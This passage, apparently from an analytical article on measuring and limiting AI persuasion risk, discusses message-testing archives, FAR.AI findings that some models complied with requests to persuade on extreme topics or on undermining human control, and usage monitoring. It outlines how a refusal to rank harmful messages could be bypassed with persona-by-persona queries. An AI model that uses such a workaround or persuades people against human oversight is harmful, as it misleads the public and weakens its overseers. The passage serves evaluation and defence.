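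Because a direct trial of message selection would need so many people, developers could build a private archive of messages that researchers have already tested. An archive of 400 messages that differ as much as the 2018 Swayable ads did, each shown to 479 people, would cost about $480,000 at $2.50 per person. On the more favourable assumption about noise in the human tests, a model with a ranking accuracy of 0.4 would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the human results, and one with 0.2 would have a correlation of about 0.17. The margin of error would be about 0.1, small enough to tell the two models apart in most cases. Developers could reuse the archive for every new model as long as they kept its results out of the training data, and they could add new messages as politics changed.

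To estimate the danger from a particular sender, an evaluator would then multiply the gain by that sender's likely audience. The same model might add seven votes for one sender and thousands for another, so a single score can't be used to estimate the danger from each.

None of this would show much about how pressure affects overseers. Testing that requires repeated attempts to persuade the same people while they make decisions they are responsible for. Researchers should report how often the worst outcome occurs as well as the average change.

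### Safeguards on ranking

Existing safety tests mostly measure whether a model will try to persuade people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of clearly harmful positions, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, even on mass murder. But GPT-5.1 and Claude refused only 15 to 20 per cent of the time when the topic was a conspiracy theory or undermining human control.

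Bickley wants safeguards to cover ranking harmful messages as well as writing them, but a simple refusal to rank would be easy to get around. A sender could have the model answer each prompt as one imagined person who has seen one message, as Ashokkumar's team did. The sender could then calculate the ranking in a spreadsheet, without the model ever comparing two messages.

Developers could respond by looking at patterns of use. Asking once how a nurse might react to a false vaccine claim is ordinary research, but asking ten thousand times with different personas and slightly different wordings of the claim looks much more like optimisation. A health agency might send the same requests to find out which rumour to rebut first, so developers would need a way to give trusted researchers access instead of blocking everyone.

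Such monitoring would mainly inconvenience senders who rely on a company's service. The remaining defences against a sender who runs a downloadable model privately are those that limit delivery. Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous detection of coordinated accounts, stronger proof of who is posting, and action against the market for fake engagement. They also propose testing detectors on simulated networks of AI agents. Defenders would then have the same problem as campaigns that test messages on simulated audiences, because a detector that works on simulated accounts may fail on real ones.
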